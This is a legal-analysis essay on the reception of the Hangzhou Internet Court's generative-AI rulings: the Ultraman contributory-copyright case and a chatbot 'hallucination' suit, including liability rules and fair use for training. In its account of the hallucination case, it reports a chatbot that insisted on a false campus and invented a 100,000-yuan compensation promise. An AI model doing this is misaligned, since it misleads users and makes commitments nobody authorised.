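# How scholars, companies and foreign commentators received the Hangzhou Internet Court's generative-AI rulings

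## The court and the liability rules behind its AI rulings

The Hangzhou Internet Court, in China's Zhejiang province, hears disputes that arise online and lets litigants conduct their cases online, from filing to hearing. Since 2024 it has decided two cases on who is liable when generative AI produces infringing or false content. In the Ultraman ruling of 25 September 2024, the court held an AI image platform liable for contributory copyright infringement, and a higher court upheld the ruling on 30 December 2024. In the hallucination ruling of December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over false information from a chatbot.

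Scholars, law firms and foreign commentators have read both rulings as signs of how Chinese courts will treat providers, the companies that offer generative AI to users. How reliable those signs are depends partly on the court's modest rank and on liability rules that leave judges considerable discretion.

### What the court hears

China opened the Hangzhou Internet Court, its first Internet court, on 18 August 2017, after a trial run that began in May. *Nation's first internet court up and running* (Cao, 2017) reported that the court had already accepted 2,605 cases, more than 1,200 of them about defective goods bought online. According to *Judicial Interpretations of Provisions of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* (Zhou, 2018), the total had reached 12,103 by the end of August 2018, and the average online trial took 28 minutes. Beijing and Guangzhou now have Internet courts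 too.

In 2018 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, assigned eleven kinds of dispute to the Internet courts, including online copyright. Copyright became a large part of the Hangzhou court's work, and it accepted 2,311 such cases in 2023. New rules that took effect on 1 November 2025 removed online copyright from the Internet courts, along with defective products bought on e-commerce platforms, online loans and what the top court regards as traditional online wrongs, such as injury to reputation. Zhang (2025), reporting for the state broadcaster CCTV in *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围*, relayed the top court's explanation that ordinary district courts should take the routine online cases so that the Internet courts can concentrate on new and complex ones. The Internet courts gained disputes over data, personal information, virtual property and unfair competition, and kept those over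 online shopping and service contracts and domain names.

A copyright suit like the one behind the Ultraman ruling would therefore now normally start in another district court. However, a provincial high court may assign further types of case to an Internet court if the Supreme People's Court approves, according to the full translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025).

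The Hangzhou Internet Court is at the district level, the lowest of China's four court levels, and appeals go to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co*, a case summary by the law firm CMS, dates the Ultraman appeal to 28 October 2024, two months before the intermediate court upheld the judgment. Neither side appealed the hallucination ruling, so no higher court has reviewed its reasoning.

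### How far a Chinese judgment reaches

Unlike English or American courts, Chinese courts do not have to follow precedent. The nearest thing to an exception is the Guiding Case, a decided case that the Supreme People's Court selects, edits and publishes, and that judges must "consult and follow" in similar disputes. There were only 229 Guiding Cases by May 2024.

*Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025) details the looser system below the Guiding Cases. Since July 2020, judges have had to search for similar past cases in several situations, including disputes for which no clear rule exists. They look first for Guiding Cases, then for the Supreme People's Court's own judgments and the "typical cases" it publishes, then for decisions of the high court in their province, and finally for judgments of the courts above them and of their own court. They can stop once they find a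 match at one level. If the match is not a Guiding Case, they may choose whether to use it.

Under this scheme, the two rulings carry little formal weight. Judges in Hangzhou's other district courts would have some reason to look up the Ultraman appeal judgment, because the intermediate court sits above them, but judges in Beijing or Guangzhou would not. The hallucination ruling, taken alone, falls within the search only for later cases in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

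Even the Guiding Cases may bind less than their name suggests. *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People’s Court and Administrative Cases*, a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, quotes former judge Guo Feng calling them "de facto binding". Xu examined more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and found no such effect. Xu's study is the better evidence on this point because it records what judges did with the cases.

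A lower court's ruling can still influence other courts if a higher court selects it. District courts can recommend their cases, through the provincial high court, as candidates for Guiding Cases. Judges must also search the People's Court Case Database, which has existed since 2024, so that similar cases are decided alike, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024). By 23 December 2025 the database held 5,216 "reference cases", which are edited summaries rather than the original judgments. The president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, has said he likes to guide the lower courts through published cases because formal interpretations take longer to write. Ideas from individual cases can also inform national guidance such as the 2026 Opinions, the top court's 24 articles of 7 September 2026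 on disputes involving AI.

### How the rulings reach the public

The court's formal rank gives it little reach, so publicity matters a great deal, and the court produces much of it. Chinese courts post notices on WeChat, a messaging app that is also a publishing platform, and the press and law firms report on them. The Hangzhou court announced the Ultraman ruling on 10 February 2025, six weeks after the appeal ended, and did not name the defendant, as China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) recorded. Its judges also write about their own work. In *2023年杭州互联网法院版权典型案例及评析* (2024), Zhang, Lu and colleagues, all from the court, selected and commented on its representative copyright cases of 2023 for the journal of China's copyright society.

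The coverage of the hallucination ruling shows how these channels combine. On 28 January 2026 the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 gave it most of a page. The title, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), announces the country's first tort suit over an AI "hallucination", meaning false information that a model states as fact. Reporters from the People's Court Daily, the Supreme People's Court's own newspaper, wrote the account of the case. The page also carried two comments, neither from a critic. The judge who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade tribunal defended the approach, and Cheng Xiao, a Tsinghua University law professor invited to comment, thought the judgment would be of great value to courts in later cases.

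Song and Wang (2026) wrote about the ruling in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, an article for the WeChat account of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, which a business site reposted on 12 January. A month later, CTILS (2026) published an article with the same title that described the chatbot in the same words. Including both in a tally of favourable notices would count the same notice twice.

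The praise may be sincere, but an expert who accepts an invitation to comment beside the court's own judge is unlikely to attack the judgment, so such comments are weak evidence of opinion in the wider profession. Law journal articles, which cite the judgments by docket number and sometimes quote them at length, are better evidence. Cheng has also written one of these, and it is considerably more demanding of providers than his newspaper comment suggests.

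### Who has to prove what

The Civil Code recognises three bases for making someone pay for harm. Under ordinary fault liability (Article 1165, first paragraph), a defendant pays only if it was at fault, which the claimant normally has to prove. For a company, fault usually means negligence, or failing to take the precautions that the law expects of it (its duty of care). Under presumed fault, the defendant must show that it was careful. Under no-fault liability, a defendant can be liable even if it was careful. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, notes that presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a law specifically provides for them. The main no-fault rule in the debate about AI is product liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product.

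An invented example shows how the choice of liability rule affects a claim. A user asks a chatbot for the last day to return a coat. The shop's deadline is 10 June, but the chatbot answers 15 June, and the user sends the coat back on 12 June and loses 500 yuan. Whichever rule applies, the user must prove the loss and show that the wrong answer caused it, but the other requirements depend on the rule.

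| Rule | What else the user must prove | What the provider must prove | Who bears the 500 yuan if the provider was careful | Who bears it if the evidence on care is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | That the provider was careless | Nothing | User | User |
| Presumed fault | Nothing | That it was careful | User | Provider |
| No fault (product liability) | That the chatbot was a defective product | Nothing about care | Provider | Provider |

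The last column matters most in practice. The company holds the records of how it trained and tested its chatbot, and a user has little reason to hire an expert to recover 500 yuan. A user who has to prove carelessness will therefore often lose for lack of evidence, even when the company was careless.

To succeed under product liability, a user must persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, that one wrong date is a defect, and that the rule covers purely financial loss as well as injury and property damage. The table assumes that the user succeeds on all three points. In a related field, Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, a study of AI that generates wrong personal information, would apply presumed fault where the provider acts as a handler of personal information, and ordinary fault otherwise.

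Fault also matters less when the claimant wants something other than money. Cheng (2026) points out in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, a journal article on AI and reputation, that a person whose reputation a chatbot is damaging can ask a court to stop the damage without proving fault. To get compensation, the claimant has to prove intent or negligence.

### When the user does the infringing

Two parties may be involved in the same copyright infringement. Someone who puts a protected film online without permission infringes directly. A video site that merely hosts the upload does not, but it may be liable for contributory infringement, meaning helping someone else infringe. That liability depends on fault, which depends largely on what the site knew.

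Under Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Civil Code, a site that neither knew nor should have known of infringement by its users has a safe harbour. It is not liable for what they did if it acts promptly once the rights holder sends a proper notice. If it ignores the notice, it shares liability for the additional harm that results. If it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing, it is liable together with the user.

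Most of the argument in such cases is about constructive knowledge, meaning what the company "should have known". Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, an article on AI platforms and copyright, explains that courts look for two signs of it. One is active involvement, such as editing or recommending the infringing material. The other is a failure to foresee and prevent infringement that a service with its capacity to manage information should have caught. Judges also weigh the type of service, how readily it leads to infringement and what precautions the company took.

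Lawmakers wrote these rules for services that store or find other people's files. An image generator makes the picture itself, but only at a user's request, and scholars disagree about which of these facts should count. Cheng treats the output as the provider's own act. The developer chose the data, the algorithm and the model, so in his view the provider cannot rely on rules meant for neutral intermediaries. Xiong, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, stresses that the platform neither stored the picture beforehand nor offered it unasked, and cannot predict what a given prompt will produce. He would keep the safe harbour and borrow from the case law on storage and search services.

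Cheng's view is closer to Xiong's than it sounds. Cheng accepts that providers cannot fully control what their models produce, and would still make them pay damages only when they are at fault. In practice, the two differ on when a provider must act. Xiong would largely let a provider wait for a notice unless it has a particular reason for suspicion, while Cheng would require it to take care before anyone complains.

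### Can a regulator's rule define negligence?

Article 1165 does not specify what care a chatbot company must take. The most obvious source of guidance is the Interim Measures, China's administrative rules on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. They prohibit providers from generating unlawful content and require them to respect other people's rights, including the right to reputation. Providers must take effective steps to make their training data more truthful and accurate, write clear rules for the workers who label it, and check samples of the labelling. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

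A regulator can enforce all of this, but it is less clear whether an injured person can rely on it in a private lawsuit. Cheng thinks they can. He argues that if a provider has a duty to keep output accurate or to prevent harmful falsehoods, breaching that duty is enough to establish negligence. He reads these as duties of effort, so one false answer does not prove a breach. Even when a provider has complied, he thinks the court should still ask whether it could have prevented the error with the technology available at the time.

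Xiong denies that the Interim Measures can be a direct basis for copyright liability, because they rest on the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, which protect national security and the public interest. He also finds the Measures inconsistent. One article defines the provider as offering a service, while another gives it the responsibilities of a content producer, and copyright law treats those two roles very differently. The Guangzhou Internet Court did rely on the Measures in an earlier 2024 judgment against a different AI image service, faulting the platform for lacking the complaint channel, risk warnings and labels they require.

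Xiong's objection is strongest where the missing precaution could not have prevented the harm. A complaint button, for example, does not stop a model from drawing a protected character the first time someone asks. Cheng's test partly answers this objection because it covers only duties aimed at the content. A court that set the Interim Measures aside would still need a standard, most likely industry practice, which the companies being judged largely set themselves.

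In the refund example, suppose the chatbot's provider never checked samples of its labelled data. If breaching the Interim Measures is enough to establish negligence, the user need only prove that the provider skipped those checks and that this led to the wrong date. If the Measures are only background, the user must also persuade the court that a careful company would have made the checks, and 500 yuan would cover little of the cost of doing so.

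## The Ultraman ruling and the dispute over what platforms must prevent

Ultraman is the hero of a Japanese science-fiction series that began in the 1960s. Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development holds an exclusive licence to his image. On 20 February 2024 it sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, which ran a website where people made pictures with AI. Twelve days earlier Xinchuanghua had won the Guangzhou ruling against a different image service. Commentators often treat the two cases as a pair, but the Hangzhou site also let users train and share their own models, which proved decisive.

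### How users made Ultraman models

An ordinary image model gives a different picture each time and may draw a particular character poorly. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) model makes the likeness dependable. Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to a small plug-in that changes only a few of the large model's parameters. A user of the Hangzhou site uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and trained a LoRA model to reproduce the character's look. Once it was published, other users could load it, type a prompt and get a close likeness of Ultraman without having a picture of him.

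The platform had adapted other developers' open-source models. It sold memberships and points, and rewarded users who published models, shared links or invited friends. Ultraman pictures and models appeared on its homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

Xinchuanghua claimed 300,000 yuan and, according to CMS, also wanted the platform to delete everything related to Ultraman, including data, and to block the character and his keywords across the site. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court awarded 30,000 yuan, including legal expenses. Its order was narrower than Xinchuanghua's request and required the platform to remove the infringing pictures and LoRA models, stop offering those models and take steps to prevent further infringement.

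### What the platform should have known

The copyright claim concerned only the right to make a work available to the public online. The court found that the platform had not infringed this right directly, because users had supplied the pictures and decided what to publish, and there was no evidence that the platform had acted jointly with them. The court also rejected any general duty to check uploads and outputs in advance. The remaining issue was contributory infringement, which depended on whether the platform should have known what its users were doing.

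In its notice, translated by China IP Law Update, the court gave several reasons why the platform should have known about the infringement. A company that adapts open-source models for a particular use and sells the result to the public should understand the content better than the model's original developer does. The platform also earned money directly from its users' creations. Ultraman is famous, and the infringement was easy to see because his picture was on the homepage and on the covers of the LoRA models.

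The court accepted that a platform usually cannot identify or control what users will generate, since the results are random. But the Ultraman add-on produced stable results, and any number of other users could reuse it, so the platform should have foreseen that infringing pictures would spread.

Finally, the court considered the platform's precautions. The user agreement said the platform would not review uploads, and Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, adds that the evidence did not clearly show a complaint channel in an obvious place. After Xinchuanghua sued, the platform blocked some content and began checking for intellectual property problems. The court took this as proof that the platform could have done so earlier.

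Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Almost every commercial AI service adapts a model and charges for it, so the business model alone would count against nearly all of them. The homepage display is much stronger evidence, but it would also have counted against a video site twenty years ago. Only the point about stable output is specific to generative AI, and it applies much more readily to add-ons trained on one character than to a general image model.

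### An appeal about something else

Only Xinchuanghua appealed, and only on its claim of unfair competition. The first court had declined to consider that claim because copyright law already gave the company a remedy. Xinchuanghua pointed to 18 images and models that somewhat resembled Ultraman and argued that the platform was running training targeted at the character.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal in December 2024. Hogan Lovells reports that the court regarded the complaint about lookalikes as essentially a copyright complaint and declined to judge the same conduct again under unfair-competition law. The court also found that the platform produced Ultraman pictures only when users supplied Ultraman material, and saw too little evidence that the company had sought an improper advantage.

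The first court had used the platform's clean-up after the lawsuit to show what the company could have done sooner, but the appeal court gave the company credit for it as a sign of a constructive attitude. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns the company's ability and the second its motive.

Song and Wang describe the case as the first in China to hold a generative AI platform liable for contributory infringement. They are right, but the appeal added little authority to that finding, because neither party asked the intermediate court to reconsider whether the platform should have known about the infringement. The court did comment on the terms of use, guidance and monitoring it expects of platforms.

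### The Guangzhou ruling

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided its case on 8 February 2024, just over a month after Xinchuanghua filed it, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. Articles from 2024 about "the Ultraman case" usually mean the Guangzhou case, because the Hangzhou court did not publicise its own judgment until February 2025.

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website that passed prompts to a third party's model, and the prompt "generate an Ultraman" was enough to produce a recognisable Ultraman. HFG's *Ultraman Defeats AI-Generated Copies* explains that, because the character was famous and appeared on major video sites, the court inferred that the defendant could have had access to the original. The court held that the company itself had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, awarded 10,000 yuan and ordered the company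 to add measures such as keyword filtering. It relied on the Interim Measures in finding the company careless.

Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world’s first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, argue that the court's focus on the duty of care helps claimants because it moved the burden of proving causation to the defendant. This avoided an evidence problem that has troubled claimants in Europe and America. They also fault the court for not first deciding whether the generated pictures were eligible for copyright. Foerg (2024), in *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, links the low damages to AI's strategic importance to China.

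| | Guangzhou ruling | Ultraman ruling (Hangzhou) |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Chat and image generation through a third party's model | Image generation and training of LoRA models |
| What users supplied | A text prompt | Ultraman pictures, settings and prompts |
| Rights infringed | Reproduction and adaptation | Making available online |
| Type of infringement | Direct | Contributory |
| Order | Filter keywords and take similar measures | Delete the infringing pictures and models; prevent more |
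| Award | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |

### Do the two courts agree?

Lawyers disagree about whether these judgments are consistent. According to *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Covington & Burling, the Guangzhou court treated producing an infringing picture as enough for infringement, regardless of what the provider knew or could control, while the Hangzhou court required fault. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, instead finds "consistent and industry-oriented" principles in the judgments. Another Chambers guide, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026), goes further and says that courts in three regions have reached a consensus.

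The main obstacle to the consensus reading is the principle that platforms do not normally infringe directly when users generate the content. Li and colleagues record that the Guangzhou court held that a platform had infringed directly in this situation. They allow an exception where the platform directly controls generation, and the Guangzhou judgment might fit within it. *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (Cai and Qiu 2026), a compliance guide by two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, attributes the result to the provider's strong control over output. But this provider only relayed prompts to another company's model. If that counts as control, nearly every image generator has it, and the general principle would rarely apply.

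The third region in the supposed consensus is Shanghai, where a court cleared a platform over LoRA models of a character called Medusa. Both guides acknowledge that the judgment was not yet public.

Still, the rulings conflict less than Covington's label of "strict liability" implies. Ran and colleagues note that the Guangzhou court considered fault when it assessed damages, and an order to stop infringing generally requires no fault. Both courts therefore looked for carelessness when deciding compensation, and Hogan Lovells accordingly reads them as imposing similar duties.

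The courts also ruled on different rights. A company can copy a picture by generating it for one customer, without putting it online for the public. The Hangzhou court's finding on online availability therefore does not settle whether Shuimu itself made infringing copies. Ran and colleagues obscure this difference by listing online communication among the rights infringed in the Guangzhou case. HFG, Ma and colleagues, and Cai and Qiu all list adaptation instead.

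The evidence differed too. According to Bird & Bird, Xinchuanghua itself had entered the prompts in the Guangzhou case. Contributory infringement requires someone else to infringe, and a licensee testing a website with its own character is unlikely to count. This may help explain why the Guangzhou court decided the case on direct infringement, although it did not give this reason.

Covington's reading fits the courts' reasoning better on the central point. The Guangzhou court treated the picture as the provider's act, while the Hangzhou court gave great weight to what users did. A provider that only answers text prompts cannot tell from the two judgments which view a third court would take.

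### Xiong's defence of the existing rules

Xiong's journal article contains the most detailed argument against courts giving AI platforms heavier duties. He would keep the existing safe harbour, so he criticises the Guangzhou ruling for treating a service as if it were a publisher. The Hangzhou ruling is closer to his view, but he is unimpressed that the court called the platform a "new type" of network service. He points out that the label added no new rule, because the court then applied the usual test and found that the platform had no duty to check in advance what it could not control. A truly new category would need its own complete set of duties and exemptions, and he doubts that legislators could write a good one while the technology is changing so fast.

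Xiong compares generative-AI platforms to search engines. Chinese courts do not expect a search engine to check every result before showing it, so he would not expect a platform that passively answers prompts to foresee every infringement. But if a platform steers users towards infringing prompts, he would presume that it foresaw the infringement, whether or not it had the technical means to prevent it.

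Between those two situations, a court must decide what a platform with a given capacity should have prevented. Xiong argues that this duty of care cannot have an objective standard. Judges have to rely on industry practice and the facts of each case, and Chinese courts reached inconsistent answers in earlier disputes over recommendation and filtering algorithms.

That uncertainty is expensive for small firms, which often cannot pay for filters or negotiate licences with rights holders as large platforms can. Xiong therefore expects that stricter duties for everyone would distort competition and discourage new services. He contrasts such uniform duties with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million users.

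He also doubts that filters would work. A video site can compare the digital fingerprint of an upload with that of a reference copy from the rights holder, but a generated picture is new each time, so there may be no match. Users can also reword a prompt to avoid a blocked term, and developers cannot reliably trace an infringing picture back to particular training data.

Xiong would therefore require a platform to change its model only when there is evidence that a specific prompt reliably reproduces protected content. After a valid notice, the platform should label the affected output as possibly infringing. It should also pass the notice to the user and let them contest it, because otherwise the platform's easiest and safest course is to remove whatever anyone complains about.

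This argument is more persuasive against the Guangzhou ruling than against the Hangzhou one. The Hangzhou platform hosted the models on its own site, where they had Ultraman on their covers and appeared on the homepage. A storage service that recommended pirated films in this way would struggle to avoid liability under the old rules too. The LoRA models also reliably linked prompt to picture, which Xiong treats as a reason to act. He and the court differ mainly on timing, since the court expected the platform to foresee that link before anyone complained. His labels would also do little for a rights holder, because the picture could still circulate.

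### Scholars who want more from platforms

Other Chinese scholars accept that fault should matter but consider the old categories inadequate. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, an article in a Xihua University journal, defends the "new type" label that Xiong finds empty. It argues that a generative service is technically neutral in its design but also intervenes in the content, so its provider should have to prevent harm as well as respond to notices.

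Huang and Yang (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, propose a two-stage safe harbour. At the training stage, developers could use works without prior permission if they disclosed information about the training, respected owners' reservations of rights, took no direct financial benefit and contributed to collective compensation. Developers would not have to make a finished model unlearn a work. At the output stage, providers would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate works from the data, reduce the model's tendency to memorise, resist malicious prompting and filter works on request. Xiong doubts that several of these technical measures are feasible.

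Yang Xianbin, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, takes a position closer to that of the rights holders in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024). Yang regards providers as both content producers and platform managers, with a duty to review content. A provider that breached this duty would normally bear secondary liability for the user's wrong, but one that knew or should have known of the wrong would be jointly liable and might even owe punitive damages. This position is hard to reconcile with the Hangzhou court's refusal to require advance review. Abroad, Wu Nan's *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (2025) uses the Guangzhou ruling to argue that careless AI providers should also be liable in Japan, even though Japan has no equivalent of the Interim Measures.

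### Did the court approve AI training?

The Hangzhou court refused Xinchuanghua's request to delete every trace of Ultraman, partly because users might keep pictures for study or private enjoyment without sharing them. In explaining the refusal, the court also discussed fair use, which is the use of a work that copyright law permits without the owner's consent or any payment to the owner, and applied it to AI training.

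The court treated data input, model training, content generation and use of the content separately, favouring leniency towards the first two and strictness towards the others. Cai and Qiu quote its reasoning that training is generally meant to extract patterns and styles from earlier works, and that the works are kept only temporarily and not shown to the public. Training may therefore be fair use if there is no evidence that its purpose is to use a work's original expression, that it has affected the work's normal use, or that it has unreasonably harmed the owner.

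CMS called this China's first judgment that training a generative model is fair use, and Ma and colleagues also write that the court recognised such training as fair use. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025), a Chinese journal article, contrasts the case with the US Westlaw decision, which rejected fair use. Ran and colleagues object that the court mentioned fair use only to reject the deletion request, and that no evidence showed Shuimu had trained its base model on Ultraman.

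Their narrower reading is more convincing. The discussion appears in the part of the judgment on remedies, and the court ordered the platform to delete the Ultraman LoRA models. Someone who trains an add-on to redraw Ultraman wants the original expression, so the remark does not protect the only training at issue. *生成式人工智能在机器学习中的合理使用问题*, another journal article, would similarly allow training for general-purpose models in general, but not for AI designed to imitate a specific target.

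The platform had not relied on the fair-use article of the Copyright Law, but the court raised it anyway. Lou, a researcher at the University of Macau, infers that the court treated fair use as a limit on the owner's right that judges must check even if no party raises it, rather than as a defence the platform had to prove. Lou therefore proposes "develop-fair use", under which courts would adjust the limit case by case, weighing the AI industry's markets against those of copyright owners, including the market for training licences.

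To support the theory, Lou likens the 30,000 yuan (about 4,200 dollars) awarded in Hangzhou to the 3,000 dollars per work offered in a proposed settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American suit about AI training. The comparison is weak because the Hangzhou sum covered legal expenses and compensated Xinchuanghua for pictures and models that users had spread online, not for training.

The appeal court declined to discuss the point. In the passage Lou translates, it explained that Xinchuanghua had appealed only on unfair competition and that the platform's users, who were not defendants, were the ones using the Ultraman works. The remark therefore has only the first court's authority.

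It also faces a difficulty in the statute, because Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the permitted uses and does not include training. Cai and Qiu conclude that training fails at this first step, before a court reaches the questions of normal use and unreasonable harm. However, a 2011 Supreme People's Court opinion allows judges, where innovation requires it, to weigh factors like those in American law. Some scholars think this lets courts permit uses outside the list, while others think it only helps them interpret the listed uses. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) warn clients that loading and storing works for training may very well infringe the reproduction right.

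Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), in *从技术本位到利益平衡*, criticise the kind of reasoning the Hangzhou court used. They argue that an account of what happens inside a model during training is a poor basis for fair use, because it misdescribes the technology and neglects the finished model's purpose. They would ask how the developer plans to deploy the model and whether safeguards against infringing output substantially reduce the risk to the original work's market. A developer claiming fair use for its training would then have to show what it had done to control the output.

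## The hallucination ruling and the dispute over fault liability

The claimant in the hallucination ruling was an ordinary user, surnamed Liang, rather than a company protecting a licence, as in the Ultraman cases. In March 2025 he signed up for a general-purpose chatbot app that ran on the operator's own language model. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, and the reply described a campus that the college does not have.

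Liang objected, but the chatbot kept replying that the campus existed. It also generated a proposal to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. When he pasted in admissions details from the college's website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

Liang sued on 25 July, asking for 9,999 yuan. The company replied that a model's output was not a statement of the company's intentions, that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing. The court agreed on all three points and dismissed the claim. It announced the result on 29 December 2025, but the judgment was still not public when Song and Wang wrote the article that CTILS republished in February. Early commentators therefore had to rely largely on the court's account.

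### Why the promise bound nobody

Under Chinese law, a promise like this one takes effect only if it is someone's declaration of intent, an outward expression of a wish to be legally bound. The court held that the chatbot could not make such a declaration because only people and organisations have legal standing. Liang therefore had to show that the promise was the company's.

According to the People's Court Daily report in 浙江法治报, the court held that the model's promise to pay did not bind the company, for four reasons. The model has no legal standing, so it cannot serve as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used it as a tool to set or convey an intention to pay. Under ordinary social understanding and business practice, Liang had too little reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. There was also no evidence that the company had agreed to be bound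 by the model's output.

Most of this reasoning depends on the facts of the case. A shop that programs its chatbot to offer refunds up to a fixed sum has used it to convey an intention, and a company could also announce that it will honour its chatbot's answers. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, is therefore a little too categorical in telling clients that hallucinated promises do not bind providers.

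The court's view of what people ordinarily believe is also open to question. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a security guard who for a time believed an AI's offer to sign his poetry for 100,000 yuan on a set date. His mistake suggests that some users do not share the understanding the court attributed to them, though it does not make such reliance reasonable.

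### Service or product?

The court began its liability analysis with the Interim Measures, which call generative AI a service. This is a weak basis for excluding product liability, because the Measures define what a regulator supervises and do not classify claims under the Civil Code. The court's conclusion depends more on its other arguments.

Its best argument was that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and that no workable quality standard exists for inspecting one. A judge cannot call something defective without some idea of what a sound example would do, and it is hard to say how many wrong answers a sound general chatbot would give. The argument is weaker for a tool sold to do one job, such as calculating drug doses, because a court could test the tool against that job.

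The court also observed that generated information is not usually highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense. However, product liability does not require high danger, and even the maker of a defective kettle can be liable. The provider's limited ability to foresee and control output does not rule out product liability either, because it exists partly to cover defects that careful producers fail to prevent.

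On policy, the court feared that no-fault liability would burden providers unduly and hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, the judge who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, developed this point in the comment beside the newspaper report. Xiao argued that a traditional product has a fairly fixed form, function and range of risks, while a chatbot produces a new response to each open-ended request. Strict liability at this early stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation, Xiao said, while fault liability would let courts develop the standard of care case by case as the technology changes.

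Xiao offered no evidence of how large the chilling effect would be. The hope that standards will develop through litigation also depends on a steady supply of cases, and users with small losses have little reason to sue.

### Three duties and a missing loss

The court said a provider's duty of care must adjust as the technology and its uses change. It drew on "dynamic systems theory", an approach in which judges weigh several factors together instead of applying a fixed checklist. It then set out three duties.

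| Duty | What the court required | The position in Liang's case |
|---|---|---|
| Banned content | Strict review for toxic, harmful or illegal material | A wrong campus was inaccurate, not illegal |
| Warnings | Clear and prominent notice of the service's limits, with an immediate warning where major interests are at stake | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface |
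| Reliability | Technical measures common in the industry | Retrieval-augmented generation and other safeguards |

Retrieval-augmented generation means searching for relevant documents and supplying them to the model before it answers. The notice on the page told users that the content was for reference only and to check it carefully, according to a Xinhua report that 浙江法治报 (2026) reprinted on 2 April. Song and Wang add that the court gave the company credit for completing the required security filings and assessments. The court did not expect the company to check every answer, because users can ask a general chatbot about anything and current technology could not do such checking.

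Liang said the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and had cost him money to check the facts and pursue his claim. The court classed these losses as purely financial. Unlike harm to a person's property or personality rights, purely financial loss cannot itself indicate that the conduct was unlawful, so Liang had to show that the company had breached its duty of care.

Liang also failed to prove any loss. The court found no causation either, because the false information had not materially affected his decision about applying. That finding is hard to fault, since he was already disputing the information about the campus before the chatbot offered him money. He would have lost even if the company had been careless, so his case is a poor test of how demanding the three duties are.

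### Approval, with conditions

Cheng Xiao's comment, which appeared beside Xiao's, mainly distinguished the duties by what counts as a breach. He wrote that a provider must prevent banned content altogether, so it is at fault as soon as illegal material appears. For accuracy, it owes only reasonable efforts, as he also argues in his journal article, and a court should weigh the effect of the content as well as the state of the technology.

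Cheng's treatment of banned content seems stricter than the court's. The court reportedly imposed a duty of strict review, and a company can review strictly and still miss something. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in the Chambers guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, also describe the test as whether the provider conducted such a review. If one illegal answer were enough to make a provider liable, as Cheng suggests, the rule would in practice be close to no-fault liability.

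Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua that the judgment had considered the law, the technology and the state of the industry fairly comprehensively. He called its conclusions preliminary. He said it would be neither realistic nor reasonable to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate. But he cautioned developers not to use this as an excuse, because they still have to meet their duties and warn users against blind trust.

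Other lawyers interviewed for the same report considered the case unusual because Liang had suffered no obvious loss and had used a general chatbot instead of a specialised application or a robot running AI software. A court might reason differently if the user had suffered a clear loss or had used one of those other products.

### What the English headlines claimed

Several English-language accounts claimed more than the court had decided. The headline of *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li Shigong, 2026), an article in the state-run weekly Beijing Review, answered "no". Yet under the court's test, a user who proved carelessness, loss and causation could win. The article also quotes a Workers' Daily commentary that attributes the result to the developer's filing, safety assessment, accuracy measures and warnings, none of which would have mattered if users could not sue.

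In *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, Li Jiaohao (2026) described the ruling as "shielding developers from liability for machine-generated falsehoods". This description also omits the condition that the developer must have taken care. Li also writes that Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling, which would make it even harder to identify an opportunity that Liang himself had missed.

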